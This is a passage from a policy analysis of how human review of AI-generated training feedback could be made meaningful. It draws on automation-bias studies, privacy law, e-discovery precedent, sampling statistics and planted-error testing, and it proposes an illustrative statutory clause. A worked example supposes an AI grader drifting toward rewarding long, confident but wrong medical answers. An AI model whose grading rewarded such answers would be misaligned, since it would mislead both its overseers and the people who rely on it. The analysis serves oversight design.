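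Neither study involved training labels, but checking an AI grader's verdict on a program takes much the same work. The grader's "pass" may also make a hidden fault seem less likely to the reviewer.

### Critiques of code

Some kinds of AI assistance have made reviewers more thorough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. To make the test fair, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each answer.

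CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors tended to write shorter reviews, and some didn't know the software libraries involved. The critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Models in 2026 are far stronger, so the gap in finding bugs has probably grown.

The contractors were still useful as a check on CriticGPT, which sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. When they started from its critique, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. Contractors and CriticGPT together found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

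Human reviewers can check an AI evaluator's criticism more easily when it points to a specific fault. If the evaluator only rates a program as bad, the reviewer has to search the whole program to find out whether that is true. If it flags line 12 as letting users open files outside a permitted folder, the reviewer can look at line 12. This helps with the faults that the evaluator reports, but the reviewer may pay less attention to the rest of the program.

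### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues sent people only the items on which the AI was unsure, and gave them help with those items. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

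The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, whom the researchers recruited online, were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among them on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is easy to check:

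gain = share sent to people × people's advantage on that share = 14.6% × 10.8 points ≈ 1.6 points

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The table gives individual raters' accuracy for some of them.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
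| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. They did very well when the AI was right but lost accuracy when it was wrong, so the help brought no clear overall gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Quoted evidence without a conclusion was the only form of help that improved judgements when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, raters reached 84.5% accuracy on the difficult sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

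In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Sending them the uncertain items still helped somewhat, and overall accuracy was 90.3%.

This method can't catch mistakes that the AI makes with confidence, because nobody reviews those items. It also depends on people being better than the AI at judging some items. As AI raters improve, those items could become fewer or harder to find.

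### Loss of skill

The World Economic Forum article argues that people learn to oversee an AI system by doing the work themselves, and that the system takes this practice away. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. By this reasoning, oversight weakens as AI becomes more capable, because people hand over more of the work and use their own judgement less often.

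The article is an opinion piece and contains no experiment on this point. Jain and colleagues' results show that practice was followed by better judgement, but not that people lose skill when they only review. The researchers asked raters for their own verdicts even when the raters had help, though raters could skip a sentence or say they couldn't assess it. The argument is most plausible for work that takes years to master, such as law or programming. It is less plausible for simple comparisons, because someone who knows that bleach damages wool won't forget it after a month of approving labels about rugs.

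As a remedy, the article proposes that people regularly work without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. In a labelling team, reviewers could judge some items before seeing the AI's choice. This would keep them in practice and give the developer independent labels for testing both the AI and the reviewers.

### The AI Act's answer to automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will do much good in its present form.

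The AI Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. The provider of a system designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer sets the workload, chooses and trains the staff, and decides how long they have for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to address automation bias, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support.

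Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of giving notice, such as a line in the manual telling users not to trust the system too much. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives reason to doubt that such notices work, since participants were explicitly warned about the biased model but followed it as often as the fair one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires more than a notice because it requires oversight to be effective.

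Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. An investigator would need many decisions and a reliable record of the right answers, which may not exist for questions such as whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions and use time stamps to look for lapses in attention.

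The focus on automation bias alone could also lead providers to encourage reviewers to distrust the system, and reviewers might then overrule good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators to find it too costly to require everywhere.

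Human oversight would be easier to test for label review than for many of the decisions the Act covers, because a developer can insert labels it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. But the result depends on which errors the developer inserts. In McAleese and colleagues' work, bugs that contractors had inserted were harder to spot than bugs that raters had previously found in ChatGPT's code, so a test built from inserted bugs could underestimate how well reviewers catch everyday mistakes.

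### Conditions for useful review

Whether human review is worthwhile depends largely on whether reviewers have independent information and enough time, whether the developer knows how often the AI and the reviewers are wrong, and whether a person can judge the items under review.

Independence matters because people who start from the AI's conclusion tend to repeat its mistakes. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and an AI judge separately assess reviews of scientific literature. The experts ranked human-written drafts highest. The AI judge gave those drafts an Elo rating (the kind of score used to rank chess players) of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2490 for drafts by GPT-5.2. This gap implies that the judge would almost never prefer a human draft. The researchers could see this bias because the experts had judged the drafts independently. If the experts had only been approving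 the judge's scores, some of them might have accepted its preference for fluent writing.

People and AI can also judge independently and have their answers combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models outperformed either alone, because the two make different kinds of errors. This is compatible with the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, where a person usually saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, whereas a pooled diagnosis gives weight to both opinions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from collaboration, but these depended on how well the AI suited the task, on training and on an appropriate level of trust.

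The time a reviewer needs varies widely. Comparing two answers about a rug may take a minute, but OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. At that rate, 10,000 answers would take one reviewer more than four working years. Even with 50 minutes, the contractors missed many bugs that the models found, and extra time helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for.

Developers who know an AI evaluator's error rate can judge whether human review is necessary and whether it is working. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data analysis, measured this rate by taking 450 verdicts from an AI judge, half "correct" and half "incorrect", and having people mark the same answers without seeing the verdicts. People rejected 22 of the 225 answers the judge had passed and accepted nine of the 225 it had failed. If the people were right, almost 10% of the judge's passes were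 mistakes, compared with 4% of its fails. In training, each mistaken pass would reward a wrong answer, so a developer with limited staff should check the passes first.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes how to decide how many items people should rate. An AI model rates every item and people rate a sample, which includes more of the kinds of items on which the AI's ratings poorly predict people's. The method gives a more precise overall estimate for the same amount of human work. However, it doesn't correct the AI's mistakes on items outside the sample, so a developer that found a high error rate would still have to fix or discard the AI's ratings.

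All of this assumes that people can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The LongDS-Bench reviewers could, because they had the correct answer. People who assess a new proof or a large piece of software may have no such reference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

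Researchers have also yet to identify the specific tasks on which human judgement improves on that of the leading models, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges after testing ways of combining human and AI judgements. A developer can look for such tasks by having people and the AI judge the same items separately and comparing both sets of judgements with trusted answers. Where people do no better than the AI, even on the items that are hardest for it, letting them overrule its labels is likely to add mistakes.

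## Wording that permits AI feedback and keeps a working human role

A law can let AI models do most of the judging and still give people work that affects the result. The four strict sample clauses don't achieve this, because none of them requires that people be able to notice a bad set of labels or stop the developer from using it. A better clause would explicitly permit AI feedback, require people to check a random sample of it, require measurement of how well they check, and bar feedback that fails the check. Privacy law and the rules for exchanging documents before a trial already contain most of these provisions.

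### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

Privacy regulators have dealt with token human sign-off on decisions about individuals for years. EU data protection authorities interpret Article 22 of the GDPR to mean that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies a computer's recommendations without influencing any result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

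Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 2026, similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". People affected by such a decision can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A reviewer who clicks "Approve" 3,000 times an hour has that opportunity, so a training law that copied this wording would allow token sign-off.

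The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed a definition. Under the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
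- take into account the data behind the decision.

The ICO wants human involvement in every decision about a person. It considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because they would leave some decisions with no human involvement. Designing or building the system doesn't count as involvement.

California's test is shorter. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency (CPPA), require the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The requirement to analyse is the most useful to a drafter because it describes something the reviewer does rather than a qualification.

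A good definition of human involvement doesn't guarantee good practice. The employment law firm Littler points out in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations* that this much human involvement may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the UK's ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, apparently without realising it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

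### Which parts carry over to training

These tests assume that a reviewer is deciding one person's case. Training instead involves many judgements that together change a model.

| Part of the test | In a decision about a person | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understands the system's output and limits | Also knows the subject of the labels |
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can reject a batch or halt a run |
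| Analysis | Examines the output and other relevant facts | Reads the prompt and the answers, not just the AI's label |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Before training on stored labels; at set points for live scores |
| Coverage | Every decision | A random sample can be enough |
| Design work | Doesn't count | Counts as influence, but not as a check |

The ICO's objection to spot checks doesn't apply to training labels. If nobody reviews a job applicant's rejection, reviewing someone else's doesn't help that applicant. Labels matter for the number and kind of errors in the whole set, which reviewers can estimate from a well-drawn sample.

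The ICO excludes design work because it happens long before any particular decision and can't alter it. Writing a constitution is different, since the text influences every comparison the judging model makes. But the people who write it don't know how the model will apply it until someone checks the results, so the law shouldn't accept writing a constitution as a substitute for checking.

### Document review in American courts

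American lawyers had to stop reading everything well before AI developers did. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, senior lawyers mark a few thousand documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from their choices and ranks the rest.

Peck (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York, appears to have given the first court approval, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had accused an advertising group of sex discrimination, and its subsidiary MSL had about three million emails to search. To train the software, MSL's lawyers marked a random sample of 2,399 documents and others they found by keyword. They were then to correct the software over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Finally, they would read another 2,399 documents,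 drawn at random from those the software had rejected, to check whether it had missed anything important. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document its lawyers looked at, except privileged ones.

Peck called it "a myth" that manual review was the gold standard. He cited research in which human reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time, close to the 72.6% that OpenAI later found among its labellers. In another study he cited, people using the software had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. Some lawyers still disagree. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) defends the superiority of human attorneys.

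However, Judge Peck didn't let MSL decide in advance when to stop reviewing. MSL had proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at $5 each. Peck rejected this because nobody yet knew how many important documents it would leave out.

Three years later, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* that it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to. He added that courts shouldn't hold the software to a higher standard than manual review, since lawyers would then avoid it for fear of litigation. Rio Tinto's lawyers planned to mark one random sample only to measure the software, not to train it. An AI developer could set aside some human labels in the same way.

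A later order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), has the best procedure for checking labels. In this price-fixing case against chicken producers, a lawyer who knew the case had to review 3,000 documents. When a party had used software, 500 came from the documents the review had accepted, 500 from those people had rejected, and 2,000 from those the software had excluded unread. The lawyer could not be told which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it. A party that had used only manual review faced a test of the same size. If the sample suggested that many important documents were still missing, the party had to continue its review and repeat the test as needed.

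ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that sampling only the rejected documents can make a review look more complete than it is, so the accepted documents need sampling too. The same is true of AI graders. Suppose a grader flags 10,000 of 200,000 answers as harmful, and people sample only the 190,000 it passed. They find that 1% of the sample is harmful, which implies that the grader missed about 1,900 harmful answers. If all 10,000 flagged answers are harmful, the grader has caught 84% of the harmful answers. If only 6,000 are, it has caught 76%. People can't tell how many are harmful without checking the flagged answers too.

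The courts also worked out what a lawyer's signature should certify. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that MSL's lawyers had to certify that they had handed over everything. Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify this with three million emails, and that the rules didn't require it. Lawyers who sign a response to a document request certify that they have made "a reasonable inquiry". Similarly, because one person can know whether people tested a sample and whether the result was within the limit, an executive at an AI company could sign to confirm both.

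The precedent has limits. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a strong motive to find mistakes, while nobody has a comparable motive to check a developer's labels. The software in these cases learned from lawyers' own decisions, so it resembles a reward model trained on human choices more than a model that applies general principles. It is also usually clearer whether a document is relevant than which of two answers is better. Lawyers can abuse the software even with an opponent watching, though Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, conclude that the right review processes can prevent this.

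### How many items people must check

The sample depends on the purpose of the check. Suppose people only want to know whether a batch has a noticeable problem, and 1% of its labels are wrong. A randomly chosen label then has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of drawing at least one wrong label among n is:

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

This reaches 95% at 299 labels. Checking them at one minute each takes about five hours, whether the batch contains 20,000 labels or ten million.

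However, drawing a wrong label doesn't help if the reviewer fails to recognise it. If p is the share of labels that are wrong and c is the share of wrong labels that reviewers catch, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

1 − (1 − p × c)<sup>n</sup>

Reviewers who catch half of all errors therefore need about twice as many labels.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Sample if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half | If they catch a quarter |
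|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 11,982 |

A pass mark requires more than finding one mistake, because people have to estimate how many labels are wrong. The protocol in *Rio Tinto* includes the standard formula:

n = X² × N × P × (1 − P) / (M² × (N − 1) + X² × P × (1 − P))

N is the number of documents, M is the margin of error, X is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and P is the expected share of relevant documents, set at 0.5 if unknown. For a million documents and a margin of two percentage points, the sample size is 2,395. For the three million emails in *Da Silva Moore* it was 2,399, so tripling the collection added only four documents to the sample. Sampling therefore suits AI feedback, where the number of judgements can grow very large at little cost.

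### Errors that reviewers miss

A pass mark is misleading if nobody knows how many errors the reviewers miss, and a developer could raise its pass rate by hiring worse reviewers. Suppose people check a sample of 4,000 labels and at least 96% must pass, the same figures as in China's test of training data. If 8% of the labels in a batch are wrong, the sample will contain about 320 errors. Reviewers who catch half of them will report about 160, or 4%, so the batch will pass about half the time. With the same reviewers, a batch with 7% errors will pass more than 90% of the time.

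Planted errors solve much of this problem. The tester takes comparisons to which experts have already settled the answer and reverses some of the labels, so that the record for the rug question shows a preference for bleach. The tester mixes these into the sample, and the reviewers know that there are planted errors but not where. If they catch 200 of 400, their catch rate is 50%, and the real error rate can be estimated:

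real error rate ≈ error rate found / catch rate = 4% / 0.5 = 8%

A handful of planted errors is too few to estimate a batch's error rate precisely. If reviewers catch 10 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, which would put the batch's error rate at about 6% to 13%. If they catch 200 of 400, the range for the batch narrows to about 7% to 9%.

The tester also needs labels that are known to be right, because reviewers sometimes reject good ones. If f is the share of good labels they reject, the estimate becomes:

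real error rate ≈ (share rejected − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the reviewers catch half the errors but also reject 10% of the good labels. In a batch with 8% errors, they will reject 13.2% of all labels, and the formula recovers the 8% error rate from that figure. The formula also exposes guessing. A reviewer who picks between two answers at random will disagree with half of the planted errors, which looks like a respectable catch rate, but also with half of the good labels. Then c equals f, the formula divides by zero, and the review provides no information about the batch.

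The catch rate depends on which errors the tester plants, so a developer that chose its own could make its reviewers look excellent by picking obvious ones. It would be better for an outsider to choose the errors, preferably from mistakes that AI judges have made on similar tasks. The developer must also remove the planted errors before training.

### Choices for the drafter

The verb may be the most important word in the clause. A person can "approve" a label by pressing a button, but has to form an opinion to "judge which answer is better", at least if the AI's choice stays hidden until afterwards. This would produce independent judgements, which in earlier experiments were more useful than reactions to an AI's choice. Reviewers could still avoid forming their own opinion by asking a chatbot. Having them work on monitored computers would make this harder, and the law could still allow tools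 that supply evidence without a verdict.

A rule that covered only stored labels would push developers towards live scores, as the narrower reading of the Chinese standards might, so the clause has to cover both. People can check stored labels before training starts, and they can check live scores at regular checkpoints, when the developer saves a copy of the model that it can return to. Training on documents that a model has written involves no feedback, so it would need a separate rule.

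Sampling keeps the human work manageable, but an average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one subject. A batch of a million labels with 1% errors might contain 10,000 labels about drug doses that are all wrong. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If one label in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including one. The law can reduce both problems by requiring separate samples for serious risks, and per-item review for a category small enough for people to read in full. A developer might then classify as few items as possible as serious, so people would also have to sample the ordinary category for serious items placed there.

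To be independent, reviewers shouldn't see the AI's answer or report to the managers who want the training run finished. The order in the chicken case met only the first condition, since the lawyer who did the blind check could have worked on the original review. Outside reviewers aren't fully independent either if they depend on the developer for their next contract. It helps if an auditor or regulator draws the sample and plants the errors, because then even a reviewer who favors the developer doesn't know which answers would please it.

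Records need to include more than a name and a time. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that inspectors can't tell from an ordinary log whether a person was able to intervene in an AI system's action. The log would also have to show that the person had the authority and enough time to do so. For labels, this means recording what the reviewer saw, what they decided, how long they took and whether the developer had already trained on the batch. Janssen acknowledges that a complete record can still be false, so inspectors would need to compare it with other evidence, such as payroll data.

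If a failed batch has no consequences, sampling only produces a statistic. The law could bar the developer from using the batch until it has corrected the problem, or require it to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer could get around either rule by drawing new samples until one passes. A bad batch with a 10% chance of passing each test has a 65% chance of passing at least one in ten, so the law should make the developer count every sample. Very harsh penalties could lead managers to press reviewers not to report errors.

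Limits and sample sizes have to be updated as models change. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. This is much faster than passing a new law, but it gives companies an easy target for lobbying, and a future minister could decide that a click counts as meaningful involvement. A legislature can guard against that by putting the basic duties in the statute and leaving only the limits and sample sizes to the regulator.

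### An illustrative clause

The following wording combines these choices. It isn't taken from any law or bill.

> 1. A developer may train a covered model on feedback from AI models if it meets the conditions below.
> 2. Qualified people must judge a random sample of the feedback without seeing the AI's judgements. They must do this before the developer trains on stored feedback, and at regular checkpoints for feedback that takes effect during training.
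> 3. An independent body must test these reviewers with planted errors and with correct feedback. The developer must adjust the results for the errors the reviewers miss and the correct feedback they reject.
> 4. The developer may use the feedback only if the upper end of the 95% range for its error rate is below the regulator's limit. If the model has already learned from feedback that fails, the developer must return to the last checkpoint that passed.
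> 5. The reviewers must have the authority to enforce paragraph 4 and must not report to the team that trains the model.
> 6. The developer must count every sample it draws and keep all samples, judgements and results for five years.
> 7. The regulator must set separate limits for serious risks and review all limits every two years.

Under paragraph 4, uncertainty counts against the developer. A small sample or a poor team of reviewers widens the estimated range, and because the upper end of that range is what counts, the batch is more likely to fail. If only the best estimate counted, a small sample would be attractive because it is cheap and might turn out well by luck. Reviewers who approve everything catch no planted errors, so the developer cannot show that the error rate is below the limit.

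### The clause applied to one training run

Suppose a developer has a judge model make 200,000 stored comparisons about household and medical questions. The developer trains a reward model on them, then runs reinforcement learning in which an AI grader gives another ten million scores. The regulator allows an error rate of up to 5%. For simplicity, suppose the reviewers never reject good feedback, because a second person settles every disagreement between a reviewer and the AI.

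Before training, the reviewers judge 1,500 random comparisons, into which an auditor mixes 400 planted errors. The reviewers catch 300 of these, or 75%. They also find 45 real errors, or 3%, which implies a true rate of about 4%. The 95% range for that rate is 2.8% to 5.2%, so the batch narrowly fails. The developer then has the reviewers judge another 1,500 comparisons. Across all 3,000, they find 90 errors, which narrows the range to 3.2% to 4.8%, and the batch passes. Including the planted errors, the reviewers have made 3,400 judgements, which takes 57 hours at one minute each.

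A reviewer can't meaningfully approve a single live score, so reviewers judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better, using pairs that the grader scored clearly apart. If they prefer the answer with the lower score, that counts as an error. The developer sets ten checkpoints, one after every million scores, and has people judge 3,000 pairs and 400 planted errors at each. Twenty reviewers can finish each checkpoint in under three hours. Training can continue during the review, at the developer's risk.

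At the fourth checkpoint, the reviewers find errors in 150 of the 3,000 pairs, or 5%. The adjusted rate is 6.7%, so the feedback fails. They notice that the grader has begun to reward long, confident answers even when the medical advice is wrong. The developer returns to the third checkpoint, rewrites the grader's instructions and repeats that part of the run. People have therefore changed what the model learns, although they read only a tiny share of its feedback.

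| | Judgements by people | Working years at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item approval of all feedback | 10,200,000 | 85 |
| Illustrative clause, without repeats | 37,400 | 0.3 |

At $15 an hour, the sampled reviews would cost about $9,400. Doctors would cost far more and might need ten minutes per item, but the work would still take about three years instead of 850.

The clause wouldn't address every problem, because reviewers can't see a hidden trait that passes between models in lists of numbers or correct errors that no person recognises. If they caught only 5% of the planted errors, the developer would at least know that human review wasn't working, but would need an enormous sample or another kind of evidence, such as software tests.

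### Costs for small developers

Fixed sample sizes disadvantage small developers, who need almost as many human judgements as large ones. For a margin of error of two percentage points, the formula in *Rio Tinto* requires about 2,370 items from a batch of 200,000 (1.2%) and about 1,940 from a batch of 10,000 (19%). People would have to check about 2,340 of the roughly 95,000 judgements in the *Autorubric* run. At 25 cents each, that would cost $585, almost fifty times as much as the AI feedback.

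The cost of qualified reviewers, auditors and legal advice might stop companies that a few hundred dollars wouldn't. The simplest solution is to exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, as California's SB 53 does. Another is to let an independent body test a widely used judge model once, so that small developers can rely on the result. That test would be less reliable for each developer, because a judge that does well on household questions may do badly on a developer's prompts about tax law.

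### Vague standards and the regulator's capacity

Someone also has to check that the human role works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to do this under the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could satisfy every item and still have ineffective oversight. Researchers can also have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many bad outputs the overseers detect and correctly override. This gives real evidence of effectiveness, but it takes money and expertise in experiments with people, and the results may not hold in a different setting or after the next update.

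Regulators could easily end up verifying human oversight with checklists alone. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. For technical robustness, these include tests such as stress testing and simulated attacks. But all seven methods for human oversight are checks on processes and features, such as confirming that an operator can take control, and none measures whether people notice errors.

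Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, with an empirical test when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For labels, a legislature can go further and require the test every time, because planting errors costs much less than a new study of overseers at work. The auditor can still use a checklist for the rest, such as the reviewers' qualifications and whom they report to.

Vagueness is harder to fix. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies won't know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The illustrative clause sets numerical limits, but they depend on how "error" is defined. Experts can agree that bleach damages wool but may disagree about whether an assistant should help someone write an excuse to miss a cousin's wedding. Nobody can plant an error in a case like that, and a catch rate measured on clear cases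 would be weak evidence of how well such cases are handled. If the developer's own constitution defined the errors, the developer could pass by writing a lenient one. The clause therefore works best for feedback on facts and serious risks, where a regulator can state what a wrong answer is. For contested values, involving the public in writing the principles is a better remedy than an error limit.

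The regulator's capacity may be the most serious constraint. In the document cases, the opposing side examined the samples at its own expense, and the chicken producers' case also had a court-appointed expert to settle disputes. An AI regulator would have to examine samples and settle disputes itself, or accredit auditors whom the developers would probably pay. It would need specialists in subjects such as medicine and programming, and a secret supply of planted errors that it renewed often.

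An inspector wouldn't need to repeat the developer's whole review. Suppose a developer reports that its reviewers catch 75% of errors, and an inspector secretly adds 100 new errors of similar difficulty to the reviewers' next sample. If the reviewers catch only 50 of them, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the inspector has good reason to reopen every batch that passed because of the 75% figure.
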